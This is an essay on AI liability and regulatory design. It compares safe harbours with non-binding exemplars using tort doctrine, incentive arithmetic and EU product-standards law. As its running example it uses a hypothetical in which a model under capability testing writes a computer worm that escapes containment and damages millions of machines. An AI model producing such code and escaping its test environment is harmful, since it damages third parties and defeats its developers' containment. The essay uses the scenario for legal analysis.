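# Safe Harbours and Non-Binding Exemplars in the Regulation of Fast-Moving AI Risks

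## The two designs and the legal terms they rest on

Safety law often places a broad duty on firms and leaves open how they should meet it. For example, an employer must keep its workplace safe, and a manufacturer must not sell dangerous products. Because such general duties give engineers little guidance, regulators usually publish something more specific, which can have one of two quite different legal effects. A safe harbour is a rule that gives a firm legal protection, which may be weak or strong, for following a specified standard. A non-binding exemplar is a published example of good practice that firms may copy, adapt or ignore, and that gives no legal protection.

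The choice between safe harbours and non-binding exemplars matters most where people learn about risks faster than regulators can revise their documents, as in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, release new ones several times a year, and a new model can have abilities, and therefore dangers, that nobody had in mind when the last guidance came out. A standard that firms may rely on gives them legal certainty, but they may still be relying on it after the knowledge behind it is out of date. An exemplar leaves firms free to improve on it, but they can also fall short of it until somebody proves that they have.

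### What each side can argue in court

Suppose a statute requires every frontier developer to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low and gives no further detail. Legislators do draft duties about this broad. For example, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), a bill on AI liability, starts from an obligation on developers of sophisticated systems to make them safe in use.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that tests what its new model can do by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a flaw in the containment and damages millions of machines. Suppose also that the regulator had published a document on how to meet the duty, and that the company had done everything in it. The document dealt only with tests and safeguards to complete before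 a model's release, because nobody had thought to write about containment during testing.

If the document is a safe harbour that creates, for example, a rebuttable presumption, the company can rest its case once it proves that it followed the standard. A regulator who wants to fine the company must then defeat the presumption, and the difficulty of doing so depends on the drafting. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), gives developers who meet official European standards a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement. Under such wording, the regulator can reply that the standard did not cover containment, so the presumption does not apply. If the presumption covers the whole duty, the regulator must overcome it before the argument about containment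 can succeed. The owner of a ruined computer faces the same obstacle only if the legislature extended the harbour to private lawsuits.

If the document is an exemplar, the company can still show it to the court, but only as evidence of what careful developers do, and it has to explain why an example about release was enough for a model still being tested. The regulator or the computer's owner can reply that the company copied the example without considering what the example omitted. In another case, the owner could use the exemplar as evidence against a company that did less than it describes.

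The gap is narrower than it may look, because someone who sues for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, already bears the burden of proof. A rebuttable presumption of care therefore does not take that burden off the company, but it can add something specific that the injured person must show and change what the judge tells the jury.

### The ladder of legal effect

A presumption is only one of the consequences a legislature can attach to a standard. The table lists these consequences in order, from the strongest protection to no protection.

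| Legal effect | What a firm gains by following the document | What the other side can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No liability for the harms that the rule covers | Prove that the firm did not meet the conditions |
| Conclusive presumption | The court must treat the firm as careful | Prove non-compliance, or an exception in the statute |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court treats the firm as careful or compliant unless evidence displaces this | Bring that evidence |
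| Affirmative defence | The firm wins if it raises and proves its compliance | Contest the proof |
| Mitigation of penalties | A smaller fine, or smaller damages | Establish the breach and collect the reduced sum |
| Admissible evidence | The judge or jury may take compliance into account | Bring contrary evidence, or cite the document against the firm |
| No stated effect | Nothing in advance | Whatever the general law allows |

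The *RISE Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would provide the strongest protection, since a developer that met its conditions would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can have much the same effect. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim about a car's design because the federal safety standard had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of designs.

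Michigan had a conclusive presumption. Hurwitz and Lu, drawing on a 2003 decision of the state's highest court, explain that the maker of a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration was treated as having taken due care, apart from some listed exceptions. Texas has a rebuttable presumption for products that meet federal safety standards. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), the court accepted evidence that at least one applicable standard was inadequate to protect the public as a way to rebut it. The plaintiff therefore has the unusual task of challenging the standard as well as the car.

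An affirmative defence puts the burden of proof on the defendant. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a firm sued in tort over a data breach has a defence if it can prove that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised cybersecurity framework. Mitigation is weaker, because the firm is still in violation and only its penalty is reduced. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, includes a version in which a firm can receive a lower penalty if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The regimes the proposal draws on can go as far as immunity, so one scheme may offer more than one of these protections.

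New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10I*, a model jury instruction, cites a 1969 malpractice case in which the court admitted as evidence the state health department's releases on how to give patients oxygen, though no legislature had promised doctors anything for following them. The US standards agency NIST offers its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance and attaches no legal consequence to using it.

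Every legal effect from immunity down to mitigation counts as a safe harbour, because a firm that follows the document knows beforehand that it will receive some legal benefit. If compliance is only admissible as evidence, a judge or jury decides afterwards how much weight it gets. A document that can serve only as evidence is therefore an exemplar, even if it looks official.

Legal protections differ in whom they apply against as well as in strength. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the EU's presumption concerns conformity with the AI Act and does not automatically become a standard in the tort law of member states, so a developer could satisfy the regulator and still lose to an injured person. Legislators can also make compliance irrelevant to damages. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, starts from the old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under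 which whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm regardless of fault or compliance with industry practice. Under that rule, neither a standard nor an exemplar would help a defendant who had caused the harm.

In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean protection for outside researchers who test a model for faults in good faith. Researchers have asked for this protection because their testing may break the model's terms of use or expose them to a lawsuit. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, uses the phrase for protecting both AI companies and independent researchers. The two protections can conflict, because protecting researchers makes it easier to discover that a developer is unsafe, while protecting the developer may make it harder to act on the discovery. Only protection for developers is relevant to the choice between standards and exemplars.

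### The common-law default

When a legislature gives a document no legal effect, courts in the United States fall back on negligence law, under which following a custom or regulation is generally evidence of care but not conclusive proof of it.

American law students usually learn the point about custom from *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither master heard the evening forecast. The lower court found that the lack of radios made the tugs unseaworthy. According to Whitney's teaching abridgement, only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, although an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in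 adopting new devices and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Hand also found that no custom existed either way, so the case did not strictly need so bold a statement, but later courts took it up.

The rule on regulations is older. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld 2014) traces it to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892). The railroad in that case had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing, but the US Supreme Court still refused it a complete defence. The Court reasoned that no legislature can fix in advance what care every case will require.

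The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sets out the modern position in its Restatements, summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim. Under section 16, obeying the statute is evidence of care, but a court may still find negligence if the defendant should have taken further precautions. Section 13 applies a similar rule to custom, which, according to a comment to that section, includes the standards of private organisations and the recommendations of government agencies.

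That comment allows an exemplar to be used in court. A developer who ignores an exemplar has broken no statute, so section 14 does not apply. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat failure to meet safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A firm that ignores an exemplar without a good reason can therefore lose a lawsuit, even though the exemplar is not binding.

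Geistfeld gives the logic of the rule in the notation that lawyers use for reasonable care. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of a harm and *L* its size. A careful firm takes the precaution if *B* < *PL*. Suppose that a firm's activity creates two foreseeable risks, *PL*₁ and *PL*₂, and that a regulator considered only the first and required a precaution with burden *B*₁ < *PL*₁. A court can accept the regulator's judgement completely and still find that the general duty called for a larger investment, *B*₂, where

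*B*₂ < *PL*₁ + *PL*₂.

In an example with invented figures, a regulation requires a precaution that costs $2 million and removes an expected loss of $10 million. A second risk carries an expected loss of $6 million, which another $1 million would remove. A firm that spends only the first $2 million has obeyed the regulation but has been careless about the second risk, which in the worm case is the escape during testing.

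By the same logic, a court has much less reason to second-guess a standard if the regulator considered the full range of risks and possible precautions and chose what it took to be the best level of safety. Geistfeld argues that compliance can then be a complete defence. How strong a harbour should be therefore depends a good deal on whether its drafters considered the risk that materialised. That condition is hard to meet for AI, and harder to keep meeting, because the next model can make a complete standard incomplete.

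To see how US courts treat compliance with industry standards in practice, Hurwitz and Lu searched reported cases, found 107 with a relevant discussion, and concluded that compliance is almost never conclusive. Their sample is modest, by their own account not comprehensive, and excludes unreported decisions, so it is better evidence of the range of judicial attitudes than of how common each one is. That range is wide. Some courts let a jury consider compliance as one factor among several, while Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer may not use it at all to defend a product's design, reasoning that the product is at issue, not the maker's conduct. Hurwitz and Lu also doubt that early AI standards will carry much weight, because a custom gains authority from accumulated experience and AI standards have little of it. There is no settled case law on frontier models to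 test this, and early settlements, like those reported in January 2026 in suits involving the chatbot company Character.AI, may delay it.

### Checkbox safety, residual duty and update lag

Three terms describe what can go wrong when a list stands in for a duty, and what can put it right.

Checkbox safety means doing what a list requires while leaving known or discoverable risks outside the list unaddressed. A firm that does only what is on the list is not practising checkbox safety if the list happens to be complete. To detect it, an investigator has to compare what a firm knew, or could easily have found out, with what it did. The best evidence is in the firm's own records, which might show that an engineer reported a hole in the containment and a manager left it open because the standard has no item on containment. Safety reports that follow a standard's headings and contain nothing specific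 to the model are weaker evidence, because a conscientious firm may also find the headings convenient.

Residual duty is the duty to deal with risks that the standard or example does not cover. It may appear in the wording, as in Article 40's limit on the presumption, or in a clause that preserves the general duty for firms that comply. A better test is whether it has been enforced. The duty has some force if a regulator or an injured person has won against a firm that followed the document, over a risk outside it. If nobody has tried in twenty years, a firm's lawyers will reasonably assume that the duty has no practical effect, though the lack of cases may also mean that compliant firms were safe. Under an exemplar the whole duty remains in force, and the question is whether anyone enforces it.

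Update lag is the time, in months, between a risk becoming known and a standard or exemplar taking account of it. It starts with the first public evidence of the risk, such as a research paper or an incident report, because outsiders can seldom establish when a developer first knew. It ends when a revised exemplar is published or a revised standard takes legal effect. If the worm's escape becomes public in March and a standard requiring containment takes effect thirty months later, the lag is thirty months, even if a committee agreed on the text within ten.

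Courts also have to deal with standards that lag behind knowledge. In a 2002 Mississippi case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the court refused to infer what the industry had known in 1974 from an engineering standard published in 1975. Other courts do admit a later standard, but only to show that a safer design had been feasible. If a firm acts after a discovery but before the standard is revised, courts therefore judge it, at least in principle, by what it should have known at the time and not by the standard alone. Tort claims often take several years to reach final judgment, and sometimes decades, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

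## How each design changes what a developer has reason to do

Courts judge a safety decision years after a firm makes it, so a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard can only estimate what leaving it out would cost. The legal effect of the regulator's document changes that estimate. This may lead firms that would have done less than the document describes to do more, and firms that would have done more to stop early.

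### A developer's sums

Suppose a developer learns of a risk that no standard or exemplar mentions. Suppose also that the expected harm is $10 million and a fix would cost $3 million, so reasonable care calls for the fix. The calculations below leave out reputation and conscience, which give many developers further reasons to act.

Under exemplars, if the firm thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay for the harm, ignoring the risk costs it $5 million in expected damages, so it spends the $3 million to address it. The 50% is the firm's estimate of the chance that, if the harm occurs, the victims will trace it to the model, sue, and win.

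Now suppose instead that the firm has followed a standard, published by the regulator, that creates a rebuttable presumption in its favour, and that the other side overcomes the presumption in 40% of the cases it would otherwise have won. Expected damages fall to 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $2 million, and the firm does nothing to reduce the risk.

Exemplars produce the same bad result if enforcement is weak. At a 25% chance of paying, the firm expects to lose $2.5 million, which is still less than the fix costs. In general, with *p* as the chance of paying, *H* as the expected harm and *C* as the cost of the fix, the firm acts only if

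*pH* > *C*,

which here means a chance above 30%. With a presumption that the other side overcomes a fraction *q* of the time, the condition becomes *pqH* > *C*. If *p* is 50%, the presumption has to fail more than 60% of the time before the firm has a financial reason to fix anything.

The opposite case is a laggard, a firm that does less than the published document describes. Suppose the listed measures would cost this firm $4 million and cut expected harm by $12 million. If the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay for the harm it causes, the measures save it only $3 million in expected damages, so it does not adopt them. Without a safe harbour, it would adopt them only if that chance exceeded one third. Now suppose a safe harbour also spares a complying firm $2 million of expected liability for harms the measures do not prevent. Adopting the measures then saves the firm $5 million, so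 it adopts them. Any relief above $1 million would have been enough.

Some of that relief may well come from the unlisted risk in the first case. At a 25% chance of paying, the presumption cuts the firm's expected liability for that risk from $2.5 million to $1 million, and that $1.5 million reduction would be enough by itself to draw the laggard in. The same protection therefore also makes the new risk cheaper to ignore.

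| Chance of paying without a harbour | Design | Listed measures | New, unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Exemplars | Firm does not adopt them | Firm does not fix it |
| 25% | Safe harbour | Firm adopts them | Firm does not fix it |
| 50% | Exemplars | Firm adopts them | Firm fixes it |
| 50% | Safe harbour | Firm adopts them | Firm does not fix it |

On these numbers, where enforcement is weak, a harbour secures measures worth $8 million net of their cost and sacrifices nothing, because the firm would have ignored the new risk anyway. Where enforcement is strong, it secures nothing extra and loses a fix worth $7 million. Much of the argument about the two designs is therefore about how likely a careless developer is to pay damages, and frontier AI has no decided cases from which to estimate this. A developer also cannot pay more than it owns, so if a harm would exceed its assets,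 its expected damages are smaller than this arithmetic implies, which moves the case closer to the weak-enforcement one.

A legislature could raise the penalty instead of offering protection. At a 25% chance of paying, any award above $12 million would make the $3 million fix worthwhile, and multiplying damages by four would raise the firm's expected payment to the full $10 million. Economists have long recommended this multiplier, which is one divided by the probability of punishment. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, shows that under a fixed fine the multiplier is right only where the defendant has just two choices, such as whether or not to fix a risk. Where firms choose among many degrees of care, it can be too large.

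### The case against safe harbours

Critics of safe harbours argue that no list of risks can be complete. This is hard to deny for a new technology, and the UK's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), saw the same problem in the much older field of finance. It argued in 2007 that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the misselling of financial products to ordinary customers. But an incomplete list does damage only if the protection extends beyond the list. Under a limit like the one in Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, *q* is effectively 1 for an unlisted risk, so the developer still has an incentive to fix it. This is the best reply to the critics, but its weakness is that somebody has to decide where the standard stops. A developer whose standard has a chapter on testing will argue that the chapter covers containment during tests, and even a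 moderate chance of winning that argument lowers what it expects to pay.

Critics also object that protection removes the reward for doing more than is required, and theory supports them. Calfee and Craswell find that when everyone knows a legal requirement in advance, firms comply with it exactly, because further care costs money and doesn't reduce the damages they owe. Exact compliance is ideal if the legislator has set the requirement at the right level, but it becomes checkbox safety if the requirement leaves something out.

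Observed behaviour fits this fairly well. In *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025), the law professor Susan Morse gives the example of lobbyists. If the government promises not to question spending of up to $10 on an official's food and drink, lobbyists will tend to spend $10, "no more and no less". Morse also describes how the Texas Education Agency told school districts in 2004 that their special-education numbers would not raise an audit flag if such students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, though nothing required districts to meet the threshold. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, but it ended so close to the threshold that coincidence seems unlikely.

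The Texas districts had been doing more than the threshold required and moved down to it. Firms that are doing less can move up, and Italian tax data suggest that this effect can be larger. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) analyses more than 26 million files from small firms and self-employed people, whom the tax authority had told that their audit risk would drop if they declared revenue above a given threshold. Declarations bunched just above the threshold, as the critics would predict. Yet the paper estimates that disclosing the thresholds raised declared revenue by 6.3 to 7.7% on average, compared with keeping them secret.

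This is good evidence that a safe harbour can get laggards to do better, but it applies only partly to AI safety. Declared revenue is a single quantity, so a taxpayer who raises it to the threshold has done more of what the authority wants. A developer who adopts every listed measure, however, may have done nothing about a risk the list doesn't cover.

Third parties can give developers more reason to follow the list. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that people whose conduct falls outside a safe harbour can suffer because others treat it as illegal, though the law does not address it, and that this is especially likely where intermediaries apply the harbour. Her example is E-Verify, a US government database that employers can use to check whether a new employee may legally work. Employers who use it avoid penalties if the result turns out to be wrong. Other proof of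 eligibility remains valid, but some employers may refuse anyone the database does not confirm, including people whose names it has misspelled, because training staff to check other documents costs money. An insurer or corporate customer might likewise ask an AI developer only whether it meets the protected standard. A developer with a better but unlisted method would then have to explain its method at every sale, and might find it simpler to adopt the inferior listed one.

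The remaining objection is that revision is slow. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the economics. He calls a legal command a "rule" if the lawmaker settles its content before people act, and a "standard" if a court or regulator settles it afterwards, as with a duty of reasonable care. In these terms, a technical standard with a safe harbour attached is closer to a rule. Rules generally cost more to create, while standards in Kaplow's sense cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. An expensive rule is therefore most worthwhile when many people will face the same question for a long time. Frontier AI has few developers, and its questions change with each generation of models, so the cost of each revision is spread over fewer uses.

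Exemplars go out of date too, however, and revising them costs money. But a firm that copied an outdated exemplar may still lose in court, whereas a firm that followed an outdated protected standard is protected, and the loss falls on whoever the unlisted risk injures. The firms that could press for a revision of the standard therefore have no reason to. A legislature could give them one by letting the protection lapse after, say, eighteen months unless the regulator renews it, although a regulator short of staff might simply renew the old text.

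### The case against exemplars

Developers do not have to follow an exemplar, but ignoring one can count as evidence of negligence. A clear exemplar therefore raises *p*, the chance of paying, because an injured person no longer has to work out from scratch what a careful developer would have done. The laggard in the example saves $4 million by ignoring an exemplar if *p* stays at 25%, but adopts the measures even without a safe harbour if the exemplar raises *p* to 35%. This works only if someone can sue. Where the victims are scattered or cannot trace the harm, an exemplar needs a regulator to back it.

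A subtler objection is that uncertainty about the law deters developers. Kaplow argues that when people can find out cheaply how a law applies to what they plan to do, their conduct is more likely to reflect its content. A developer who cannot tell which safeguards will count as enough may hold back a useful product, or choose a familiar safeguard over a better one that is harder to defend.

Whether uncertainty makes firms more or less careful is a different matter, and Calfee and Craswell show that it can do either. Let *x* be the amount of risk a firm runs, *B*(*x*) its benefit from running it, *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others, and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court finds that much risk unlawful. The firm maximises *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). Society would prefer the level *x*\*, at which a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit. At that level, the firm's gain from running slightly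 more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*).

The term before the minus sign is the part of the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for, which gives it a reason to take too much risk. The term after it is the expected cost of a higher chance of being liable for the entire harm, which gives the firm a reason to be too cautious.

Suppose that *L* is $10 million, that one more step of risk adds $1 million, and that the chance of liability is already 50%. The firm expects to avoid paying for half of the added harm, a gain of $0.5 million. If the step also raises the chance of liability by ten percentage points, the firm expects to lose 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million, so it is more careful than is best for society. If the step raises the chance by only two points, the expected loss is $0.2 million and the firm takes too much risk. The result depends on how much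 extra care lowers the chance of liability and on how damages are measured. If the court awards only the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty can only make firms less careful.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, add that uncertainty may cost a firm a lot while changing its behaviour only a little. A firm that has already chosen its best level of effort gains little by adjusting it, but the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval reduces its profits directly. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it. AI companies' complaints about vague duties are therefore probably sincere, but they are weak evidence that vagueness makes products less safe.

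Cautious firms may also copy the exemplars anyway, which would leave regulators with box-ticking compliance and without the certainty a safe harbour would give. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, calls a version of this the compliance paradox. Principles are supposed to leave firms free to innovate in how they comply, but a firm that does not know what enforcers will accept may behave conservatively. Black adds that regulators too can settle into conservative interpretations, particularly if politicians give little support to tough enforcement. Advice can then become something like a rule without any legislator deciding that it should, as it did when building professionals in England relied on official fire-safety guidance before the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

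The mathematics above helps explain the copying. If firms expect courts to rely on an exemplar, matching it greatly reduces their chance of liability, while going further reduces it only slightly more. So they have a strong reason to match the exemplar but only a weak one to exceed it, much as under a safe harbour.

In the first case, a firm that copies an exemplar still faces $5 million for the unlisted risk, which the harbour would have reduced to $2 million, so its lawyers have a reason to ask what the exemplar leaves out. How firms read the exemplar also matters. In *Regulating by Example*, Morse and Osofsky (2018) argue that examples in agency regulations are best interpreted by analogy, as lawyers read earlier cases. A firm that reads an exemplar on pre-release tests this way would ask what danger the tests were meant to catch and whether it can arise earlier, and so would identify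 the risk of escape during testing. Morse and Osofsky were writing about examples inside regulations, which they consider as much a part of the law as the rest of the text, so applying their method to a document that is only advice requires some goodwill from the firm. Several differing exemplars for the same duty would also help, since a firm cannot copy them all.

The financial crisis was the largest test of the permissive approach, but it did not settle the debate. The FSA had championed principles over detailed rules, and after the Northern Rock bank failed, a parliamentary committee found a "substantial failure of regulation". Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, concedes that the approach's reputation took "a severe battering", but adds that detailed rules did little better. The FSA had also never abandoned detailed rules, and its handbook still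 ran to several thousand pages in 2008. Black had already argued that the two kinds of rule need each other, because firms exploit gaps in detailed rules unless broader principles cover them. For AI, that would mean keeping a general duty in force to cover gaps in whatever standard a legislature protects.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a sequence for regulating frontier AI. Legislators would begin with high-level duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and third parties closely monitored how developers complied. Governments would urgently build up expertise, and the regime would become more rule-based as good practice emerged. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules written by in-house experts towards a more principle-based approach, so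 the proposed order is a judgement about the current state of AI, not a general law of regulation.

How specific a requirement should be is a separate question from what legal protection it carries. A detailed document can be an exemplar, and a vague one could in theory support a presumption. In practice the two are linked, because a firm can hardly prove that it has followed a vague document. Exemplars therefore fit best in an early period of regulation by principles, and safe harbours become more attractive later. The proposal lists the seven assumptions it rests on so that others can contest them.

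One consideration is that the risks are poorly understood and change rapidly. This looks truer in late 2026 than when it was written. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents, sometimes in large teams. A 2024 list based on what a chatbot might tell a malicious user would have covered little of this.

Another assumption is that many safety practices are still at an early stage. Schuett and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests had relied on this method, but newer research suggested that intervening in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older method would have entrenched it. Schuett and colleagues therefore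 suggest that standard-setting bodies specify objectives, such as a level of robustness against users who try to get round the safeguards, and leave the technique open. Methods for aligning and monitoring models remain imperfect in 2026, so the assumption broadly holds. It never held for every requirement, though, because Schuett and colleagues thought that regulators could already specify what information developers must report. A harbour for reporting would have been defensible even in 2024.

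They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, since they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. This is still true for the most capable systems, which the companies keep to themselves for a time. It is less true for research that can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study. The best of these are now only some months behind the most capable systems.

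The assumption that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest is still plausible, but it does not help to choose between the designs, as the paper acknowledges. A company that underinvests in safety may abuse a vague duty, and it may equally game a precise rule. The assumption implies only that somebody must check what developers do.

They also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, because there are only a handful of them and they are rich. This is true of the largest companies, and it is compatible with Baker and Raskolnikov's observation that such firms will pay for clarity, since a firm that can bear the cost of uncertainty may still want to avoid it. It is less obviously true of smaller developers of open-weight models, so the case for an early safe harbour would be stronger if legislators extended the same duties to them.

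Schuett and colleagues' last two assumptions are that the regulator has limited expertise and information, and that it is still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Governments have gained some expertise since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading models. But a regulator still depends on developers for much of what it knows about unreleased models.

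The argument depends most on the claim that assessing is easier than specifying, which is also its least supported claim. It is convincing for flaws in what a developer has submitted, such as a test that does not measure what the company says it measures. It is much less convincing for omissions. An official can notice that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) ignores containment during testing only by thinking of containment, and an official who can do that could also have put it on a list.

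If regulators cannot spot omissions, developers will not expect to pay for them, and *p* stays low whatever the statute demands. The paper therefore calls for building regulatory capacity urgently. A legislature that adopts the paper's principles but postpones building that capacity ends up with exemplars and only a 25% chance that a developer pays for an omission. In that case, the laggard ignores the listed measures and nobody fixes the new risk.

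## Harmonised standards in EU product law

The European Union has run a safe harbour for manufacturers since 1985. It covers toys, lifts, radios, machinery and many other goods. A firm that follows a standard is protected only on the matters that standard covers, and this limit is the best answer to critics of safe harbours. Officials, courts and testing firms have had four decades to argue about what particular standards cover, so their experience is a good guide to whether such a limit works.

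### The New Approach

In the 1970s the European Economic Community tried to write technical detail directly into its laws. One 1974 directive dealt only with rear-view mirrors on tractors. Each text needed the agreement of every member state, and the work fell far behind the market. In May 1985 the Council of member states' ministers adopted the New Approach. Legislators would set only the essential requirements that a product must meet before sale, and standards bodies would work out how to meet them. The standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them complied with the law. A manufacturer could still depart from the standards if it proved that its product met the essential requirements.

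Two later acts supply most of the rules and procedures. Decision 768/2008 is a template for product laws. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes it as a set of reference provisions that legislators apply to each sector. They include the wording of the presumption of conformity and a menu of procedures for checking products. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how the European Commission requests standards, gives them legal effect and deals with objections to them.

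### From a legal duty to a protected standard

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014, which covers products from phones to baby monitors, is a good example of the whole procedure. Article 3 sets out the essential requirements, some as broad as the duties in AI bills. For instance, certain devices must have safeguards that protect the user's personal data and privacy, but the directive does not specify what those safeguards are.

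The Commission then asks one or more of three European standards bodies to write a standard and sets a deadline. CEN covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical ones, and ETSI covers telecommunications. Member states vote on the request in a committee, and the bodies have a month to accept or refuse it. A technical committee of experts from the national standards institutes drafts the standard. Many work for manufacturers, who know the products best and can spare the time. The committee circulates a draft for public comment before the national institutes vote on the final text. A 2025 evaluation by the Commission, which Ashton summarises, found that too narrow a range of people took part.

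Hired consultants then compare drafts with the request, and the Commission and the standards body assess the finished text. If the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes its reference (its number and title) in the EU's Official Journal. The protection begins only on publication there, so a finished standard can be on sale for months without giving this protection to those who follow it.

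Once the European Commission has cited a standard, authorities must presume that equipment conforming to it meets the essential requirements that the standard covers, a rule the Commission restated in a December 2025 decision on radio standards. The manufacturer assesses the product's risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to the product rules expects manufacturers to assess risks even when they follow a standard in full, so that they can check whether it covers all of them. This is meant to stop manufacturers from treating a standard as a checklist, but it is hard to enforce because the technical file normally stays with the manufacturer until an authority asks to see it.

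National market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale and can order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall them. Under Article 42 of the directive, which follows the 2008 template, an authority that finds a risk to health or safety in fully compliant equipment must still require the manufacturer to deal with it. This residual duty is written into the law, so courts do not have to infer it.

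Whether a manufacturer fears that duty depends on how often authorities check. Ashton reports that in 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, or about 46,000 across the EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imported items, down from 203 two years earlier. When customs and market surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces in spring 2025, 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests found a danger in 84% of the products. The authorities chose these goods because they expected problems, so the percentages do not represent the whole market. They do suggest that sellers who ignore the law altogether are a bigger everyday problem for the EU than manufacturers who follow a standard too narrowly. These sellers are the laggards in the earlier arithmetic, and no presumption of conformity will attract them if they expect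 no inspections.

### What a manufacturer must show without the standard

A manufacturer may depart from a harmonised standard, but it must then do more to show that its product meets the essential requirements. Under the 2008 template, its technical file must list the standards it applied, in full or in part, and describe how it met those requirements where it did not apply a standard. It must support these descriptions with design calculations, examinations and test reports. A manufacturer that followed the standard can rely mostly on test results showing that it did so.

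Some laws let manufacturers assess their own products only if they have fully applied cited standards. Article 17 of the Radio Equipment Directive sets this rule for its requirements on cybersecurity, privacy and fraud. A manufacturer that has applied the standards only in part or not at all, or has no cited standard to apply, must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The notified body either examines the design or approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.

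The main benefit of the harbour is therefore often procedural. A manufacturer gets to market without paying for an outside assessment and waiting for the result, which matters as much to a small firm as the promise of an easier defence later. Awkwardly, a device with an unusual but excellent security design receives closer scrutiny than a conventional one that just meets the standard. Morse's worry about intermediaries who treat anything outside a safe harbour as suspect applies fairly strongly here, although the EU at least gives the better design a lawful route to market and an expert whose job is to understand it.

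### How the Commission narrows or withdraws protection

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard if it believes the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The objector sends the Commission a detailed explanation. After consulting national experts, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard, cite it with a restriction, restrict an existing citation, or withdraw it. It can also ask the standards body for a revision. Companies, consumer groups and independent researchers cannot lodge a formal objection themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

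A restriction removes the presumption from only part of a standard. In January 2015, for example, the Commission cited a standard for earth-moving machines but withheld the presumption from the clause on the operator's view from the driving position. A manufacturer could still rely on the standard for the brakes, but it had to show separately that a driver would notice a person standing close to the machine.

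The safeguard procedure begins when a national authority restricts a product. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states and explains whether the fault lies in the product or in a shortcoming of the standard. If another government objects, or the Commission has doubts, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If it attributes the problem to the standard, it must start the procedure for formal objections, so a problem found in one country can end the standard's protection in all member states.

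The European Commission can take a long time to decide whether a national measure against a product is justified. In September 2023, the French radio agency ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 after tests showed that a user's hand or leg could absorb more radio energy than the law allows. Apple soon prepared a software fix for French users. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025), on whether the French measure was justified, is dated 19 August 2025, almost two years after the order. The merit of the arrangement is that France could act without waiting for the decision, but other countries got the general lesson only when the decision was made.

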